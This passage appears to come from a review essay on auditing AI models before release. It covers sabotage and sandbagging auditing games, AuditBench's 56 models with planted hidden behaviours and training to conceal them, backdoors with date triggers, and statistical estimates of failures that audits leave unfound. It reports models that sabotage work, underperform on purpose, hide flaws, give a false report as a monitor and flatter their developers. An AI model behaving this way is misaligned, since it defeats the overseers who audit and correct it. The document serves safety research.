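A later auditing game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), used five versions of Claude. Three sabotaged work for Anthropic and two did not. The auditor was Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. He had two hours to judge all five models, using transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool.

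He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two. But he knew he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it from an audit.

Even so, Petri's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three. The evidence for the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost in the averages. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was one of the most helpful. This supports scoring transcripts for strangeness, at least when a person reads the ones that are flagged.

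Auditors did worse in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and couldn't reliably tell which ones did. Extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities sometimes improved the honest models too, so treating improvement as a sign of sandbagging led to false accusations.

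These games each leave out a different part of the problem.

| | Auditors know what kind of flaw to look for | Auditors don't know what kind of flaw to look for |
|---|---|---|
| They know that the model has a flaw | Finding the trigger in a model known to contain one | Anthropic's game with the 52 errors |
| They don't know whether it has a flaw | The sabotage and sandbagging games | An audit of an ordinary model before release |

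Organisers could get closer to a real audit by handing over a batch of models, some with planted flaws of different kinds and some without, and not saying what to look for. Grading would be difficult, because a model with no planted flaw can still have other flaws. In the sabotage game, one of the two supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman treated this as a warning sign but found no further clear evidence of sabotage. If the organisers had asked only whether anything was wrong with that model, he could reasonably have said yes and been wrong according to their answer key.

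## Whether planted flaws can measure the discovery of unforeseen ones

A single auditing game can show that people can find a particular flaw, but not how often auditors succeed or which tools help them most. Measuring that takes many flawed models and an auditor that can start afresh on each one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them and had an AI agent audit them all. But the researchers had thought of every behaviour they planted, so it isn't clear what the agent's success rate implies about flaws nobody has thought of.

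### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of their behaviours are familiar worries, such as flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and invented citations. Others are stranger. One model grows more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

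The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, Claude acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and they trained Llama to imitate the answers in these and 3,000 ordinary conversations. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They provoked confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers without the admissions. The milder version of this training taught Llama to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, also taught it to avoid the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

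The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to a model, keeps a research log and writes a file on each suspected behaviour. Once it has produced 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the guesses with the description of the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess captures that behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

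The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that never spoke to the models and submitted the same ten common faults every time would succeed in 29% of audits if four of the 14 behaviours were on its list. The real agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the models.

### What the tools added

| Tool the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
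|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use techniques that also helped in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but the agent gained nothing from them when it had to write each prompt itself. The agent never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The batch versions of the tools have another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, then return all the results. When a batch tool had the model that favours Anthropic write users' messages, that model invented users who claimed to work there. The agent then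 compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 audits of the two versions of the model with milder concealment.

Tools that read or change a model's internals did less well. On document-trained models with milder concealment, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and on models with the stronger concealment they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment and the agent investigated those confessions.

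Sheshadri and colleagues give one example of a sparse autoencoder helping an auditing agent. A model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits by chatting with the model, and in eight after it saw the autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government. But the researchers had used this model and eleven others to develop their tools, and three other tools led the agent to the same answer in 14 or 15 audits.

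The Petri transcripts changed which behaviours the agent found. It found deference to users 41 times out of 64, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare only 37 times, down from 60. The researchers had used Petri's standard seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the models far fewer questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. A list of threats written for another purpose had therefore narrowed a search that was meant to be open.

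For unforeseen flaws, the most worrying misses are those in which the agent had the evidence but misread it. For example, one model was given the planted flaw of becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a flaw it already knew.

### How much depends on the planting

Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with milder concealment, and in 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with stronger concealment. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours.

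Raw-text continuation was the best tool overall because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded on 86.6% of those with milder concealment and 82.6% of those with stronger concealment. Its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained half. As in the 2025 game, a model trained on documents about its own flaw will sometimes reproduce their content when it continues raw text. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

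A developer who chose tools by the overall ranking would therefore be relying on a feature of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on flaws planted in many different ways, because nobody knows which way produces flaws most like those of future models.

### The circularity objection

A more basic objection would apply even if the planting were perfect:

1. To plant a flaw on purpose, somebody must first describe it.
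2. To score an audit, somebody must compare the auditor's findings with that description.
3. Every success is therefore the discovery of a flaw that somebody had already described.
4. A flaw that nobody could have described in advance can't be in the test.
5. So the success rate doesn't measure how often auditors find such flaws.

This objection is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. A high score does show that an auditor can find a flaw without knowing beforehand what it is, which is often the ability a developer needs. An auditor who could find flattery without looking for it would have been very useful to OpenAI in April 2025. The objection matters when someone treats the score as evidence about kinds of failure that no one has conceived of.

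An auditing agent that finds 58% of planted flaws might find a larger or smaller share of unforeseen ones, because a flaw that nobody imagined can still be easy to detect. Claude's spiritual bliss came as a surprise, but anyone who read a few of its conversations with itself would have noticed it. A subtle loyalty to Russia is easier to imagine but hard to detect. The benchmark score is therefore not an upper limit on the agent's success rate with unforeseen flaws. Planting another hundred flaws of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of the success rate on planted flaws, but it wouldn't bring that estimate any closer to the rate on unforeseen ones.

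AuditBench may also overstate its auditor's ability, because Claude models acted out the behaviours, wrote the documents, investigated the models and graded the guesses. An agent built on Claude probably finds self-promotion easier to recognise when it is done the way another Claude model would do it.

### An agent that knows there is something to find

Critics often mention circularity together with other weaknesses of planted flaws that need quite different remedies. One is that the agent knows a flaw exists. AuditBench tells the agent this and instructs it to keep exploring even when it feels certain that it has the answer.

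Organisers can fix this by including models with no planted flaw, as in the sabotage and sandbagging games. They would also have to change the scoring, because an agent that always submits ten guesses accuses every model of something. Even if the agent did well under the new rules, it would only have found flaws that somebody had already thought of.

### Real flaws that count as misses

A model with a planted flaw can also have faults that its builders never intended. If the agent reports only one of these, it fails the audit, even if its report is true.

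This happened on a large scale in an early version of AuditBench. After the audits, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for any misbehaviour other than the planted kind. It found models that finished their answer and went on to write the user's reply. A classifier written for this fault found it in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the data for that training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. On prompts chosen to test the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

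So the benchmark contained a real flaw that nobody had planned. It was visible to the agent in a fifth of the transcripts, but the answer key didn't include it. Under the published instructions, garbled text and formatting artifacts are even described as definitely not what the agent is looking for. Ruling them out makes sense in a game with a planted answer, but it's a bad habit to teach an auditor of real models.

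The scan is encouraging because it found the invented user messages even though its instructions didn't mention them. It also flagged other oddities that the researchers couldn't reproduce in about 17,000 further samples, so people still had to sort the real fault from the false leads. The test was fairly easy, since the fault was an ordinary kind of training bug and very common in the affected models. Later comparisons with the original Llama revealed some rarer side effects, including invented facts and off-topic tangents.

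Graders could credit such discoveries by checking whether each reported behaviour recurs on new prompts and is absent from the original model. That would take much more work than matching guesses to a description.

### The marks that planting leaves

Planting may also mark a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 planted models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of random web text and, for each of the first five token positions, calculated

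δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They converted δ into the tokens it most resembles, and also steered the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered questions. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Its δ most resembled the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". None of the web text had been chosen for any connection to cats.

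Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send the two models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the planted models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. But when they tried the method on models with ordinary, broad chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. A tool that works well on planted flaws might therefore find nothing in a real update.

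The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model does better in training when it is biased toward cake regardless of the input. When they removed the δ direction, the models did worse on the planted data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but in one small Llama model it also weakened the intended false beliefs.

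A simpler giveaway comes from the way language models write invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such documents to train models to believe false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted one. This is probably because words for surprise were much more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web text, so the models learned to associate the planted facts with surprise. An auditor who knew this could win many auditing games without learning anything about models whose flaws came from somewhere else.

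Slocum and colleagues warn that such effects can make auditing games artificially easy. They recommend keeping words like "unexpected" out of the documents and mixing in as much web text as planted text. They also put a marker at the start of each planted document, so that the model learns to mention the fact mainly when the marker is present. Even then, the models mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

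Training a finished model on invented documents can also make it worse at telling fact from fiction. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, planted four of the AuditBench behaviours in a Qwen model this way, and the model's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. An auditor who noticed this would have found a genuine defect and a strong hint that somebody had tampered with the model, but the finding would count as a miss under the answer key.

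Their remedy is to train the model's earlier, pre-trained version on the documents and add the resulting change in weights to the finished model:

new weights = finished weights + (pre-trained weights after the documents − pre-trained weights before)

This reduced Harry Potter's chances to 25%. In Llama, though, it also weakened the planted behaviour, which scored 42.5 out of 100, compared with 74.6 under the usual method. Concealment training, which includes some demonstrations of the behaviour, closed most of that gap.

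Weak planting is also a problem, because an auditor can't find a flaw that the model barely has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't assume a model holds a false belief they tried to teach it, and that checking is as hard as finding out what any other model believes. Behaviour is easier to check. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each AuditBench model in 50 situations that should bring out its flaw, and all 56 models showed their flaws more often than the original Llama did.

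The traces left by planting a flaw make it easier to find than a natural one, but training the model to conceal it probably makes it harder. GPT-4o didn't hide its flattery, and the insecure-code model from Betley's team was openly hostile. The two effects won't cancel out exactly, and their balance will differ between tools.

Some real flaws may also leave traces. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, list the auditing games among the experiments whose results may not carry over to ordinary training, because the planted subject is unusually prominent in the model. But they point out that companies sell narrow fine-tuning to customers, and that a future model's tendency to scheme might be prominent even when it isn't scheming. For a business that has fine-tuned a model on one narrow task, a planted-flaw benchmark could be quite a realistic test.

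### Stranger flaws and unfamiliar kinds

Better planting would remove the traces but not the circularity. The easiest way to reduce the circularity is to have people who think unlike the auditors choose the flaws. Nurses, fraud investigators and novelists could each propose behaviours, and engineers who never meet the auditors could plant them. Someone would still have thought of each flaw, but audit
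results could be compared across the groups who proposed them. If an agent finds 50% of the flaws that safety researchers proposed and 48% of those that outsiders proposed, that would suggest its success doesn't depend much on sharing the researchers' ideas. If it finds only 15% of the outsiders' flaws, the benchmark has mostly measured how similarly the agent and the researchers think.

Researchers can also develop a tool on some kinds of flaw and test it on others. AuditBench partly does this, since the researchers adjusted their tools on six of the 14 behaviours. But the overall success rates include those six, and the two groups contain similar behaviours. Deference to users was in the development group and flattery was not, although both are forms of sycophancy.

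A stricter split would keep related behaviours together and report the held-out results separately, but it would hide the held-out kinds only from the tool's designers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was presumably trained on a lot of text about sycophancy, disloyalty and reward hacking, so none of them is new to the agent.

### Flaws without an author

Ordinary training produces flaws that nobody designed, such as the extra user messages in AuditBench, and auditors could practise on flaws like these. A laboratory might train 50 models on different realistic mixtures of data and rewards, without planting any flaws, and ask auditors what had gone wrong.

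*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a paper from Evans's group, introduces the inductive backdoor, which falls between a planted flaw and an unforeseen one. With an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, for example an assistant that turns malicious only in 2027. With an inductive backdoor, the data contains neither, and the model arrives at both by generalising. An auditor therefore can't find the flaw by searching the training data for examples of it. But if researchers choose the data because they expect a certain result, they have still designed the flaw.

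Using accidental flaws avoids the circularity, but graders then have no complete list of the flaws. They can try to reproduce each reported flaw and calculate the share of reports that are correct, but not the share of flaws that the auditors found. An auditor who submitted a single correct report about a model with thirty flaws would therefore get a perfect score.

### Replaying the discovery of emergent misalignment

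Researchers can test an auditor on a model whose failure people discovered late. They would give the auditor only what was available before the discovery and see whether the auditor flags the problem. Researchers can check the result because the flaw is now known, even though nobody had identified it at that point.

Emergent misalignment suits this well. Anyone can recreate the effect in an open-weight model from the published code and data, and the discovery date is known. The cut-off should be November 2024, when Betley's team noticed the effect, rather than the publication date, because the team described its experiment to other researchers before publishing.

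| Part of the test | Choice | Hindsight it should keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A language model whose training text ends before November 2024 | Having read about the effect |
| Models | The insecure-code model, its secure-code twin and 18 others with harmless narrow training, in random order | Knowing which model to suspect |
| Prompts | 200 drawn at random from a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 | Choosing questions now known to provoke the behaviour |
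| Instruction | Describe how each model's answers differ from the original's, and rank the differences by how much they matter | Asking about malice |
| Success | Hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions appear among the top ten findings for all 20 models | Deciding afterwards what counts |

The 200 prompts have to be enough for the behaviour to show up. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 6% of a broad set of open-ended questions, and a smaller model facing everyday requests would probably do so less often. At a rate of 1%, 200 prompts would produce two misaligned answers on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. The auditor would have to find these among 4,000 answers from all the models. It might well catch one if it reports the single strangest answer from each model, but it would miss them if it averages its impressions.

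The secure-code twin is a control for lucky guesses. If the auditor labels both models hostile, it is either reacting to code training or labeling every model hostile.

An auditor trained on nothing later than October 2024 is much weaker than today's models, so its failure might only reflect that weakness. A current model would be a fairer test of current auditing, but it has very likely read about emergent misalignment and might recognise the pattern from one nasty answer.

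To check for such knowledge, the organisers could describe the experiment to each candidate auditor and ask it to predict the result. Betley's team did this with researchers, who didn't predict it. An auditor that confidently predicts broad malice has probably read about the result. But an auditor may pass this check and still have absorbed some of that knowledge, so passing is weaker evidence of ignorance than an early cut-off.

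Hindsight is harder to remove from the organisers. Anyone designing this test today knows that the way to expose the insecure-code model is to ask it about something other than code, and the table above relies on that knowledge. Organisers may also be tempted to adjust the design until it works. If they try ten versions, each with a 10% chance of flagging the right model by luck, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed.

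Researchers should fix one procedure in advance and run it unchanged on several failures, each with its own cut-off. Candidates include the model that behaved as if it lived in the 19th century after learning old bird names and, if OpenAI were willing, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's replay of the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet this standard because the company had improved its monitors after studying the attack. The scan of the AuditBench transcripts came closer because its instructions were not written with the extra user messages in mind.

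A successful replay would partly answer the circularity objection. Nobody had named the failure by the cut-off date, so the auditor would have found something unforeseen at the time. But replays can only use failures that people eventually found, mostly by talking to a model or reading its output. Tools that work the same way will therefore look good in replays, while a tool suited to failures that conversation never reveals would have nothing to find.

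Organisers could avoid hindsight by recording an audit's findings before anyone knows which failures will emerge. A laboratory would audit today's models, seal a ranked list of, say, the top 20 findings for each, and compare the lists two years later with the failures that had come to light since. The lists must be short, because a long enough one would match almost anything. The laboratory would also want to fix any serious problem immediately, and the failure might then never come to light. It would have to confirm those findings before repairing the model and count them separately, or the tool would lose credit for its most useful discoveries.

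## Estimating what a search has left unfound

A developer deciding on a release can't wait two years to learn what its audits missed, but its test results already contain some information about the failures that testing hasn't found. Three simple estimators can extract that information without a list of the missing failures or an exhaustive search.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial had a chance p of failing, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/10,000, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. In general, when no trial fails, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

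A failure rate at that bound would still produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is no higher than one failure in 100 million uses would require 300 million trials.

The bound holds even if nobody defined the failure beforehand, as long as someone would recognise it. But the trials must be independent. If the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt nearly always gets the same kind of answer, the developer has little more than 100 independent trials and a bound of about 3%. Some published counts have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of one task, and a Gemini report that counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds.

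Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a harm occurs in either 1% or 0.5% of answers, and the two rates are equally likely. After 520 harmless answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. A clean result on 520 answers is therefore good evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones.

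Kaur adds that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can replace many trials. In her invented example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But designing such an attack normally requires some idea of what the model might do wrong, so this approach is least useful for unforeseen failures.

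### Failures seen only once

When tests do reveal failures, the number that are the only one of their kind helps estimate what is still unfound. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 4 of the 200 are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 4/200, or about 2%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it partly to Alan Turing.

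We can see why by picking one failure at random from the record and treating it as if it had just arrived. It will look new if no other failure in the record is of the same kind, which is true of 4 failures in 200.

With only 200 failures, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an earlier guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the true chance is within 36 percentage points of the estimate. That margin allows for bad luck and the worst possible mixture of kinds. The typical error is at most about 5.5 points, based on the results in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), so the true chance could easily be 5% instead of 2%.

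The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures. If they separate flattery about business plans from flattery about poems, more failures will be the only ones of their kind, and the estimate will rise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes this effect when a program sorts texts by wording and treats paraphrases as different kinds. If the testers put every failure under "harm to users", none will be the only one of its kind, and the estimate will be zero.

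The 2% is a chance per failure, not per session. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 sessions with at most one failure each, the chance that a session produces a new kind of failure is 4 in 10,000. In 100 million similar sessions, there would be about 40,000 failures of kinds never seen in testing, though all of them might be trivial. The estimate is also almost no help in judging the risk of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a billion sessions, because such a failure contributes so little to the total.

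Developers who watch this estimate during testing may be tempted to stop as soon as it looks low, and some will stop when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks.

Their method tests claims such as "at least 1% of sessions still produce a new kind of failure" by betting against them. In a simplified version, the stake starts at 1, grows by 1% after each session without a new kind of failure, and shrinks by 99% after a session with one. About 300 uneventful sessions in a row bring the stake to 20. If the claim were true throughout, the stake would reach 20 at most one time in 20. The full method combines bets of different sizes that start at different times, because new kinds of failure become less likely as testing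 continues.

Li and colleagues' method doesn't require a fixed list of the kinds of failure. A developer could, for example, count a failure as new if none of the existing fixes would have prevented it. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one valid only if the data are checked once.

### Two auditors and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws. Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws in a model and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws. If that auditor found half of all the flaws too, there are 30:

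estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. Neither auditor needs a description of the flaws in advance, but somebody must decide when two reports describe the same flaw. The calculation also assumes that the auditors work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. With numbers this small, chance can also change the estimate considerably. An overlap of 12 would put the estimate at about 2 unfound flaws, and an overlap of 8 would put it at about 10.

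Shared blind spots distort the estimate more. Suppose the model has 60 flaws, and neither auditor can detect 30 of them. Of the other 30, the first auditor finds two thirds and the second finds half. On average they report 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, as before. The estimate is still 5 remaining flaws, but the true number is 35.

The formula tends to underestimate the number of remaining flaws when the auditors are alike, because they find many of the same ones. Two copies of one auditing agent might each find 20 flaws, with 19 in common, which would imply that almost none remain. The formula tends to overestimate when the auditors use very different methods. If one reads transcripts, the other studies the model's internals, and they share only 2 findings, the formula might give a total of 150 flaws. That is probably too high, but it at least encourages the auditors to keep looking.

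### Failures that never enter the count

All three estimators depend on somebody recognising failures. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean trials put an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, instead of 3 in 10,000. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, the trials put no bound on its rate. OpenAI's A/B tests of the April 2025 update recorded flattery as a success, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

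Because an LLM judge can make mistakes, Li and colleagues have a more reliable labeller check some of its verdicts. This corrects for failures that the judge misses and the labeller catches. Flattery that both rate highly would still go uncounted.

The estimates also apply only to uses that resemble the tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses agents that are allowed to act unsupervised after a series of approved actions. Their record shows how often they fail when a person is checking, but the operator needs to know their failure rate without those checks. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, and an error of that size would turn the 30,000 possible failures into 630,000. Li and colleagues can adjust their bound for a difference between testing and deployment, but only if the developer knows what the difference is.

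A developer can partly check the 2% estimate after release. If it is right, about 10 of the next 500 recorded failures should be of new kinds. If 60 are, either the tests differed from real use or the estimate was too low by chance, and the developer should expect more new kinds of failure.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a failure. But a prompt that the model passes may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to predict failures that don't appear in a small test.

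One method measures, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer exhibits a chosen behaviour. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to estimate the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this pattern.

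The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened on far larger sets. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a standard curve to all the test queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

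| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten. A minority must therefore have been very far off, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

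For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specified sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

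The method starts by measuring how likely a behaviour is, so the behaviour must be defined beforehand. It also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and it doesn't account for attackers who learn from failed attempts. A developer could use it to predict when a known danger will first appear, but not to discover an unknown one.

### Probabilities too small to sample

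ARC has studied events so rare that random sampling would probably never produce one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small models with one, two or four layers eight types of random strings, such as Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. The true frequencies were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers measured them by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of string, but limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

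Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample, then corrects for this. If an output occurs on one input in a million, researchers might choose inputs so that it occurs on one in a thousand. In the simplest case, each input that produces the output is sampled 1,000 times as often as normal, so they count each occurrence as one thousandth of an occurrence.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that causes it. In its most successful version, the researchers split each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combine every first part with every second part. They get n² artificial samples from n real ones and count how many would produce the output. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated.

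Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat naive sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) later pointed out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to estimate too high, which is the safer error for a developer worried about catastrophes. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, eight steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 100 million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

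Researchers have also begun to estimate risks for complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model gives them.

ARC still hopes to work from the model's internals because some triggers may be too hard to find. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves well until it believes that the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. An algorithm that examined the model might find three neurons, one of which checks the president's name, and calculate that something bad would happen if all three were active together. It could do so without an input that activates all three.

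An audience member asked how to choose test inputs for a trigger that nobody could predict. Hilton suggested randomising enough details that some combination might activate the trigger. That helps with an unforeseen trigger but not with an unforeseen kind of harm, because the estimate needs a formal definition of the catastrophe. Hilton acknowledged that writing this definition is a separate problem.

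The definition of a failure can be broad. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. A developer could similarly ask a judge whether an answer is seriously wrong in any way. But, as with anomaly flags, false alarms would far outnumber real cases if the failure had a probability of one in a billion.

### Methods that miss the same things

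If every method misses something, using several can catch more. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the methods failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one.

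To see which is closer to the truth, they compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to be aligned early in training. By their table, training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Adding training on AI ratings and training in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model doesn't help with any of the five, because both techniques are vulnerable to them too. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering make a better pair because they share only one vulnerability. That vulnerability, which six of the seven techniques have, is that a model may carry its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

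These theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, concern ways of training models, not safety evaluations. But the same arithmetic applies to methods of finding failures. The table assumes that each method misses 20% of failures. In the last column, no method can find 10% of all failures, and the methods' misses among the rest are independent.

| Methods used | Failures missed if all misses are independent | Failures missed if 10% are invisible to every method |
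|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Several methods used to look for unforeseen failures probably resemble the last column. Petri, Hodoscope and the comparisons of models' answers all begin with what a model writes or does, so they can miss a failure that the tested situations never bring out. Many also rely on language models with similar training to judge or summarise the results. Methods that examine a model's internals aren't necessarily independent either, since the anomaly detectors succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks.

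Researchers can plant flaws and record which ones several methods all miss. This measures some of the overlap in what the methods miss, but only for flaws that somebody thought to plant.

Dung and Mai recommend often prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions. If three methods together miss 10.1% of failures, adding a fourth of the same kind might lower that only to 10.0%. A much weaker method that misses 60% of failures would lower it to 6.1%, provided it is as likely to catch the failures the other three miss as any others.
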